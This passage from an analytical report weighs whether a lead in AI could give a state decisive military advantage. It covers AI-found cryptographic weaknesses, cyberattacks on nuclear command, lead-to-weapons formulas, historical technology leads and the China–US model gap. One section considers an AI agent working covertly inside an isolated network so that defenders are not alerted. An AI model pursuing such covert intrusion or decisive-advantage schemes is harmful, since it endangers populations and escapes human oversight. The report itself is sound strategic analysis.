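AI also began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other improved on earlier attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

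The next findings did concern cryptography in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and have not published their methods.

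Both companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, had said in a joint statement with two other government offices that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

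### Isolated nuclear systems

These events are good evidence that AI can find flaws that human experts have missed for decades. A state can no longer rely on a shortage of skilled hackers to keep its launch network safe. The events are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could stop a launch.

An attacker who broke the encryption on a launch network might read its messages or forge new ones, such as a false order to stand down. That would help cause delay and doubt, but it wouldn't by itself block a genuine order, which could still arrive by another channel. The attacker would also need access to the network first, and breaking the encryption wouldn't provide that if the network isn't connected to the internet.

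Nuclear command systems may also use different encryption. The NSA told operators of sensitive government and military networks to find and remove several common encryption methods. But Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that none of those methods is approved for US national security systems, which include military command networks. The guidance also includes no claim that anyone has broken them. An American attacker would need to find weaknesses in Russian or Chinese launch systems, and the companies' statement doesn't cover those systems.

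Isolation creates a further problem for an AI attacker. Hackers often control their software from outside the target's network, but the messages they exchange with it can alert the defender. An AI agent could avoid this by working alone inside the network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that such an agent might have to run on whatever memory and computing power it found on the target's machines. The defender could run larger models on better hardware nearby. A superintelligence that needs a data centre can therefore plan the break-in, but it may have to rely on a far less capable AI to carry it out.

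Isolated systems still depend on outside suppliers for parts and updates. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists stronger supply-chain attacks and new ways of disrupting command and control among the nuclear threats that government and laboratory researchers are studying. Modernisation may add to the risk by replacing old equipment with software that has more code and needs more updates. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI is entering nuclear systems before adequate safeguards exist, and calls for safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

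### Defenders can use the same tools

An AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner, who has the design documents and can test the real network. In their August letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the companies say AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses that have built up for years. The cryptographic findings also led to repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. In a July comment that Willison (2026) reposted, the cryptographer Matthew Green said this was an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones.

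Governments move more slowly. A presidential order from June gives American agencies until 2030 and 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. The NSA warned that some equipment bought without the new protections might need costly replacement. A country that discovered a flaw in its rival's launch network could therefore have years to use it, unless the rival found it first.

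The reply is also weaker for a country that is behind in AI, since its own models might miss flaws that the leader's could find. Such a country would still know its own network better than any attacker, and it could use defences that don't require advanced AI, such as keeping old radios in service, writing orders in advance and giving commanders permission to act if they hear nothing.

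## How large a lead would be needed against a rival that also has AI?

A country that is behind in AI will probably reach the leader's present level eventually, through its own research or by copying. The time this takes is the leader's calendar lead. To dominate a rival, the leader has to turn that lead into working weapons before the rival can prepare a response.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of military technology. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough.

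### The Gulf War comparison

Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991. The coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and the Iraqis had had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition should have needed three to five times as many troops as Iraq, according to a rule of thumb cited in Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness. Instead it won the ground war in 100 hours, destroying more than 3,000 tanks and losing 31. Aschenbrenner credits guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

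The war is good evidence that somewhat better technology can decide a conventional conflict quickly. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition only had to destroy enough of its army to win. Against a nuclear-armed rival, a government would also have to prevent nuclear strikes on its cities, because it could not accept losing 31 cities the way it could accept losing 31 tanks.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of lead. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in weapons that its forces already owned and had trained with, while a country that leads in AI is ahead in its ability to do research and still has to design the weapons, build them and teach its forces to use them.

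### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

A simple formula converts one kind of lead into the other:

design lead = calendar lead × research speed

A research speed of 10 means AI lets a country do ten ordinary years of weapons design in one year. A lead of one calendar year then equals ten ordinary years of design work.

| Research speed | 3-month lead | 1-year lead | 3-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
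| 2 times | 6 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 100 times | 25 years | 100 years | 300 years |

Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, which means research would run somewhat more than 10 times as fast as usual. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would produce a gap of 20 to 30 years, like the one in the Gulf War, but a one-year lead would produce only about half of that. For a three-month lead to produce the same gap, research would have to run 80 to 120 times as fast as usual. His claim about a lead of months therefore requires much faster research than his claim about a lead of years.

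These are leads in design, and construction takes time too. If the leader has just finished designing a system of satellites and interceptors that will take three years to build and deploy, a rival one year behind will reach the same design level two years before the system is ready. If both countries keep working at ten times the ordinary speed, the rival will do the equivalent of another 20 years of ordinary research in those two years. The leader will have advanced too, and can update its software and improve later batches, but much of what it has in orbit will be based on the old design.

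Research speed doesn't change the two-year figure. Even if research ran at 100 times the ordinary speed, a rival one year behind would reach the design two years before the leader finished the three years of construction. Faster research helps the leader if it also shortens construction, or if it leads to a weapon that the rival can't counter quickly even after working out how to build one.

The rival's own response takes time as well. If the rival can't begin until its AI is as good as the AI that the leader used, the leader has a period of advantage, or window, whose length is:

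window = calendar lead + rival's response time − leader's build time

If the answer is zero or less, the rival's countermeasure is ready before the weapon and no window opens.

| Calendar lead | Leader's build time | Rival's response time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 1 year | None (response ready 1 year early) |
| 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
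| 3 years | 3 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3 months | 3 years | 1 year | None (response ready 21 months early) |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1 year | 14 months |

A short lead can therefore be enough if the leader has almost nothing to build, but a one-year lead may be useless if construction is slow. In his longer study, Pimpale allowed three to five years to build a missile shield. With a one-year lead, the shield would open a window only if the rival took more than two to four years to respond after that year ended. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that Golden Dome would give a rival time to respond even if it were built in three years, the official estimate, which the essay considers generous.

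Robot factories could change this result. If they cut the build time from three years to one, a leader with a one-year lead would have a one-year window against a rival that needed a year to respond. Aschenbrenner expects such factories, but the factories would also take time to build.

Submarines are a harder case for the defender because navies replace them so slowly. Pruet and colleagues give an example in which undersea sensing advances ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the science would be 50 years beyond the level expected when the last Columbia-class submarine retires. Such an advance might come from better superconductors, which could make magnetic detectors more practical at sea. By February 2026, AI had shown some promise in the search for these materials, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

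If a rival needed ten years to design and build quieter submarines, a leader that was one year ahead and took three years to build a detection network would have eight years to use it against the existing fleet. The rival would have quicker options, though, such as decoys and more land-based missiles. If it caught up in AI, it could also build its own detection network, which would not protect its submarines but would put the leader's at risk too.

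### Preparations a rival can't see

The formula assumes that the rival starts its response when its AI catches up. A rival that can see the weapon being built and counter it with ordinary technology can start much sooner. Suppose a radar satellite programme takes three years to complete. If the rival notices the new satellites after six months and covers its roads over the next six, its launchers will be hidden two years before the programme is complete, even if its AI has not caught up.

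As Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, rivals would notice large construction projects but perhaps not better analysis of information that a country already collects. Two of the five routes could therefore begin with little visible construction:

- Disarming strike: software could find mobile launchers in existing satellite pictures and intercepted signals, and new guidance software could make existing missiles more accurate.
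- Cyberattack on nuclear command: the attacker needs computers and access to the target's networks, but no new factories or satellites.

Missile defence and economic outgrowth both require construction large enough for satellites to photograph. Technological lock-in is harder to classify, because the research could be secret but the largest data centres are hard to hide.

The research might also stay secret. Pruet and colleagues say AI developers should help answer several questions, including whether AI will make important discoveries inside a data centre with very little for outsiders to observe. Until now, major advances have needed many people and large investments, which slowed them down and gave other countries some idea of what was coming.

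A hidden advantage could last longer than the formula implies, because a rival that doesn't know about the threat has no reason to hurry. The advantage would end if the rival took precautions for some other reason, or if it developed similar software and tried it on its own launchers.

But a disarming strike has to defeat several kinds of weapon at the same time, so the windows have to overlap. With a three-month lead, software that takes a month to deploy might expose the rival's mobile launchers until the fifteenth month, when the rival's response is ready. If the network for finding submarines takes three years, the launchers will have been safe again for 21 months by the time it is finished. To keep them exposed until then, the leader would have to keep the software breakthrough secret, even though the rival could see the submarine network and would have a reason to check all its defences.

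In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might provide a decisive advantage even before they are widely deployed. His examples are hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten to kill every opposing leader, and new biological weapons. Hacking fits the argument best because it requires the least construction. Someone would still have to manufacture the drones and get them close to their targets. Threatening leaders or spreading disease could do terrible harm to a country, but its submarine crews could still retaliate.

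### Windows of vulnerability

Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves and turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. He told 80,000 Hours that when it does, there are "windows of vulnerability", and that the balance may change from one year to the next.

A very fast intelligence explosion could open such a window, but so could ordinary progress in AI if the threatened government were slow to respond. The Soviet Union's delay in adapting its submarines opened a similar window during the Cold War. A government might be slow because its leaders don't believe the threat, its armed forces disagree about the remedy, or its budget is already committed.

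The leader's institutions cause delays too. Winter-Levy said that even if a technical breakthrough came overnight, a state would need much longer to test it, rewrite its military doctrine and change its procedures. In the formula, these delays count as part of the leader's build time. The leader would probably need more testing than the defender, because it would be planning a nuclear attack that had to work the first time.

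Earlier advances in nuclear weapons came slowly enough for rivals to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers what might have happened if the United States had obtained fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. It argues that the United States would have been strongly tempted to attack before Soviet forces became more varied, and that the Soviet Union would have been tempted to attack before the United States could use its advantage.

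The prospect of a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if no country ever gains one, because governments act on what they expect. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state has a stronger motive to strike first if it thinks its opponent is about to gain such an advantage.

A country might also choose not to use its lead. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy said this was partly because American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate such an attack and didn't want to be seen as the aggressor. The case is only a partial guide, since a government that expected its rival to gain superintelligence within a year might feel much more pressure to act.

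### Why a defender may need less AI than an attacker

A defender doesn't have to match every advance the attacker makes, because it only has to keep the attacker from being nearly certain of success. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that in many areas a state could protect its deterrent without being at the technological frontier. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, said that other countries may not need AI as good as the leader's, as long as the leader's AI still struggles to see through chicken wire over a road.

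If so, a large lead in AI may give a country a much smaller lead in the contest between finding weapons and hiding them. A rival three years behind in AI could be only months behind in that contest, or not behind at all.

Pimpale agrees that building more silos, submarines and mobile launchers would work in the short term, but replies that AI would make the leader's weapons cheaper while the rival's costs stayed the same. He adds that the leader could run several large projects at once, and the rival would have to answer all of them.

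For example, suppose a shelter costs the rival $10 million to build and the leader $50 million to overcome. The rival can afford to keep building. If AI cuts the leader's costs tenfold, overcoming the shelter costs only $5 million, half of what the rival paid. But if the rival's AI catches up a year later and cuts its costs tenfold too, each new shelter costs $1 million, and the leader again has to spend five times as much as its rival.

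The reply is therefore strongest when the lead lasts for many years, or when the rival can't get comparable AI at all. With a lead of a year or less, the leader would have to finish most of its construction while its costs were still lower than the rival's. The reply is also weaker against cheap countermeasures such as nets and decoys, because a rival can afford many of them without AI.

Pimpale concludes that a country falling behind has to act before the gap becomes overwhelming. It could try to slow the leader by disrupting its supply chains or sabotaging the training of its models, though he warns that bombing data centres would probably start a war. A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but he sees little reason for the leader to sign one if only its rival would benefit.

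Countries without their own AI industry are in a worse position. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear deterrent mostly buys time, which helps only a state that can use it to improve its AI and its forces. China could do this. Russia has far more warheads than China but, according to the essay, almost no ability to compete in AI, so its forces would eventually become obsolete unless another country supplied it with chips and models. Simple countermeasures might delay that for a long time, but Russia would have to keep finding new ones as the leader's technology improved.

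### How much is AI speeding up research?

A tenfold increase in research speed is a common assumption in this debate. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They quote the chief executive of Microsoft, who hopes to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, which would be the same rate. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science down by helping researchers get good predictions out of flawed theories.

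There is more evidence about AI research itself. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

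That does not mean that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of research. On this view, the company was catching up after a delay, and AI need not have sped up the research. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements, whereas if AI is driving the change, loss should keep falling at the same rate or faster. Nine months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

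Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve and explained that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. He thinks the data should make people more confident that AI progress is accelerating. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it.

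Broader measures show smaller changes. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The fourth measure, based on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

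The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), looked at the companies separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Since each company sped up only once, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with research.

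These broader measures don't show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss data. METR proposed a reason on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, so better text prediction may not bring an equal improvement in solving long problems.

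Google DeepMind has given two different impressions of how much AI is speeding up its work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By this he meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors.

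Both could be true. AI might do a large share of the work while computing power, slow experiments or the tasks that people still do limit the overall pace. Progress might also be getting harder, so that a lab needs AI's help just to maintain its previous pace. The October finding carries more weight because it came from a formal assessment, although the situation may have changed since.

None of this evidence measures research on weapons, which will probably speed up less than research on AI. An AI researcher can run most experiments on a computer, but an engineer designing a submarine detector eventually has to test it at sea. If AI only doubled the speed of weapons research, a one-year lead would equal two ordinary years of design. A country would then need to stay 10 to 15 years ahead in AI to gain the technological advantage that Aschenbrenner says the coalition had over Iraq.

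## Would an AGI lead last, or would rivals catch up?

A lead of a year or two would matter much less if every rival eventually caught up. Technological lock-in is the claim that some never would, because the first state to reach AGI could make its lead permanent. Amodei makes a version of this claim when he describes a "runaway advantage" for the country that first has AI building better AI.

A leader might do this in three ways:

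- Improving faster: an intelligence explosion leaves the rival further and further behind.
- Keeping secrets: the rival has to work everything out for itself.
- Blocking: the leader denies the rival chips, sabotages its data centres or threatens it with force.

A country that leads in AGI might stay ahead by improving faster, keeping its methods secret or blocking rivals. Only blocking could plausibly work forever. Progress in any field eventually slows, and a leader that has run out of easy improvements stops pulling away from a rival that still has some left. Secrets leak, or someone else works them out. But faster improvement and better secrecy might give the leader enough time to start blocking rivals, so the strongest argument for a lasting lead combines all three.

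### How long earlier leads lasted

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered cotton spinning (first mill) | Britain, 1771 | United States, 1790 | 19 years |
| Atomic bomb (first test) | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb (first test) | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Missiles with independently aimed warheads (first deployment) | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 5 years |
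| Stealth combat aircraft (in service) | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |

Britain tried to keep its technology from rivals by banning the export of textile machinery and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorised the designs and sailed for America in 1789 anyway. Britain lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machines in 1843.

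Britain's industrial lead lasted much longer than its monopoly on the machines. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain still produced about 23 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1880, compared with 15 per cent for the United States. By 1900 the United States was ahead, with 24 per cent to Britain's 19. Steam-powered gunboats had helped Britain defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, but British industry never gave it similar power over France, Germany or the United States, which were industrialising too.

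Spies helped end the American lead in atomic bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviets a year or two, so perfect secrecy might have stretched the monopoly to five or six years. American intelligence analysts had expected it to last longer. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

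A technological lead can end up hurting the country that had it. The United States was the first to deploy missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads. Soviet missiles were larger, so once the Soviet Union mastered the same technology, it could fit more warheads on each missile. By the late 1970s, American planners feared that a Soviet strike could destroy American missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the American deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

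Stealth aircraft are the best historical case for a long lead, but secrecy doesn't explain the lead. Lockheed's engineers relied on a theory of how edges scatter radio waves, which the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in 1962. The Soviet Union had the idea first but could not turn it into an aircraft. Still, weaker countries could threaten stealth aircraft without building their own. In 1999, a Serbian unit shot down an American F-117 with a missile system designed around 1960.

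### What the United States gained from its nuclear monopoly

The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan, which surrendered within days, though historians dispute how much the bombs contributed compared with the Soviet declaration of war. The United States gained much less from its nuclear monopoly in dealing with the Soviet Union. Between 1945 and 1949, Stalin installed communist governments across Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin. The Americans responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal. Stalin also continued developing his own bomb.

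The American monopoly on atomic bombs had some value. It reassured Western European governments after most American soldiers had gone home, and it may have made Stalin more careful about starting a war. During the Berlin crisis, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as an implied nuclear threat, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

American threats were weak partly because the arsenal was small. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. It took 39 men more than two days to put one together. In May 1949, a committee of senior American officers examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender. The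 Red Army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

American leaders also had the political reasons for restraint that Winter-Levy described, including their reluctance to look like the aggressor.

Believers in lock-in can fairly reply that the American nuclear monopoly ended before the United States had built many weapons. By 1960 it had more than 18,000, and a monopoly then would have supported far stronger threats. An AGI leader with automated factories might get through this early stage much sooner. Unlike AI, a bomb also can't help design its successor, so a nuclear lead had no tendency to grow by itself.

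### What studies of diffusion have found

Technological diffusion is the spread of a technology by copying, trade, theft or independent discovery. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured it for 15 technologies in 166 countries since 1820, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology about 45 years after its invention, though the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

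Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries now adopt new technologies much sooner after rich countries than they used to, but that the gap in how heavily they use them has widened. A country can therefore have a technology for decades and still fall behind.

The 45-year average includes many countries with little money and few engineers, so it is a poor guide to China. A large state that fears for its security will try much harder to catch up than an average country deciding whether to build railways. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how quickly armed forces adopt an innovation depends on what it costs and how much they have to reorganise to use it. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganisation. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and reorganisation, and hardly any navies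 have tried to match the American carrier fleet.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying weapons has become harder. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships comparable to Britain's new Dreadnought. China tried for much longer to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, with help from cyber-espionage, but in their view had still not succeeded. A modern fighter has far more parts that affect one another, and much of the knowledge needed to make them work together comes from the experience of engineers and suppliers, which a thief doesn't get by stealing the blueprints.

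A trained AI model is much easier to copy than the chips it runs on. The model is a file, and anyone who stole it and had enough suitable chips could run it almost at once, without knowing how its makers had trained it. Making the most advanced chips, however, requires lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells.

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that getting a general-purpose technology first, such as electricity, matters less to a country's power than spreading it through many industries, which takes decades. Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put new machine tools to use. If AI follows this pattern, the country that uses it best could overtake the country that invented it. AGI might break the pattern, since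 a system that can do an engineer's job reduces the need to train engineers, but factories would still have to install equipment and change how they work.

### How far behind is China?

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a larger gap, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

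The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (programming the parts of a website or app that users see). Its results were more mixed on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published itself. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

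The gap was much wider in hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Still, a country could be almost level in everyday programming but well behind in the skill it would need to attack a rival's command network or defend its own.

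Some widely quoted figures for the gap are percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. These percentages are a poor guide to how long China would need to catch up. A model that scores 94 per cent on a test is only three points behind one that scores 97, but it makes twice as many mistakes.

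By late November the gap between American and Chinese models may have been growing again. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies use internally. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December were found with unreleased models. The American lead may therefore be longer than public tests indicate, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

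The evidence fits a lead of roughly four to nine months, which has neither disappeared nor clearly grown since 2023. That is far from a permanent advantage. But a lead of the same length would matter more if research sped up. At 100 times the ordinary speed, seven months would produce as much design work as 58 years at the ordinary speed.

### Copying answers and restricting chips

China has stayed this close partly through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". They can do this as long as they can ask the teacher questions, even without its program or trained weights.

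AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation from November, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this method appeals to developers who are short of computing power, because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it.

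In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. American officials had already warned Chinese regulators at a July meeting in Chengdu that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft but made no specific commitments, according to an American official. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models.

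The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak hacking results lend some support to the charge. A distilled model would probably be weakest at tasks that the original model refuses to do, and American companies restrict how much their models help with hacking. But Moonshot may just have put less effort into training that skill.

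People also disagree about how much distillation matters. The American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If Washington is right, American companies could lengthen their lead by limiting access to their best models, though they would lose some sales. Limiting access would achieve much less if distillation is only one of several factors.

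American developers have also built products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

A follower that relies on distillation can stay close but has trouble getting ahead. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, distinguished two kinds of follower in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Some do all their own research and are just slower. They spend nearly as much as the leader, but the leader can't stop them from following by cutting off access to its work. Others follow by watching and distilling the frontier models, so they depend on the leader to keep those models available, and Leicht is not sure it will.

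The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It loosened some of the rules in 2025, but on 16 November 2026 it said it would tighten them again. Developers need chips to train a model, and users need them to run it. A country that stole the leader's best model but had a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. Chip controls could therefore preserve part of a lead even after secrecy failed.

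Nobody knows how large that part would be. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They suggest that governments start tracking how much AI output of a given quality each country can produce.

Chip controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips and to get more out of the ones it has. One way to get more out of them is distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so American policies on chips and distillation depend on each other. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and Chinese developers still need chips to train and run the distilled model.

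A winner-takes-all outcome would mean dominating America's allies as well as China, and those allies could build their own models. Leicht estimated that a group of wealthy democracies could develop a competitive frontier model for around $500 billion over four years. He thinks they could afford it, but doubts that any finance ministry would agree today to pay its share. He also worries that a reliable lead of a few months, or more realistically a year, might compound into a lasting research advantage, in which case copying the leader four months late would offer little protection.

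### When AIs do the research

Most past technology leaked through people. Slater memorized textile designs and took them across the Atlantic, and Fuchs passed documents to a Soviet courier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that AGI would remove this weakness, because once AIs do the research, very few people will understand the important secrets and a foreign government won't be able to place a human spy among the researchers. He thinks it would be easier to stop AIs from leaking secrets than to stop a whole industry of people. A country deep in an intelligence explosion would also have much better AI to defend its computers, making them very hard for a rival to hack.

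Kokotajlo's argument is also about speed. Suppose engineers in another country need a year to buy a new product, take it apart and learn to make it. If the leader's research runs at 100 times the ordinary speed, the leader will have made the equivalent of a century's progress by then, and the copy will be worthless.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, agrees that spying and hacking would probably decline. But he suspects they account for only a small part of the spread of technology, and that selling products and publishing results matter more. When a company demonstrates a new kind of AI, its competitors learn that it is possible and roughly what it can do. A company with superintelligence would also have good reason to sell abroad, because foreign workers and factories would make its AI more productive. Davidson also questions whether AI would speed up invention more than copying,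 since imitators already have the product to work from.

Whether a lead would last depends on who has the AI. Kokotajlo imagines a leader with superintelligence and rivals with only people, while Davidson imagines rivals that have good AI of their own or access to the leader's. China is closer to Davidson's scenario today, because it has its own AI industry and is months behind. If the gap stayed that short but research became extremely fast, China's position would look more like the one Kokotajlo describes. Davidson estimates that a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027* might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He concedes that copying the leader might then be too slow for rivals to catch up.

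Independent discovery is harder to stop than copying or spying. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret. Within a few years, academics in the United States reinvented and published it. Pruet and colleagues use this case to distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet discussed, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world. Anyone clever enough, including an AI, can work out a technological secret. A rival with capable AI might therefore discover the principle behind a weapon without stealing anything.

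The leader would still have the advantage of being first. But secrecy would make its lead permanent only if it found ideas that the rival's AI could not find later, and there is no obvious reason such ideas should exist.

### If software progress slows before industry catches up

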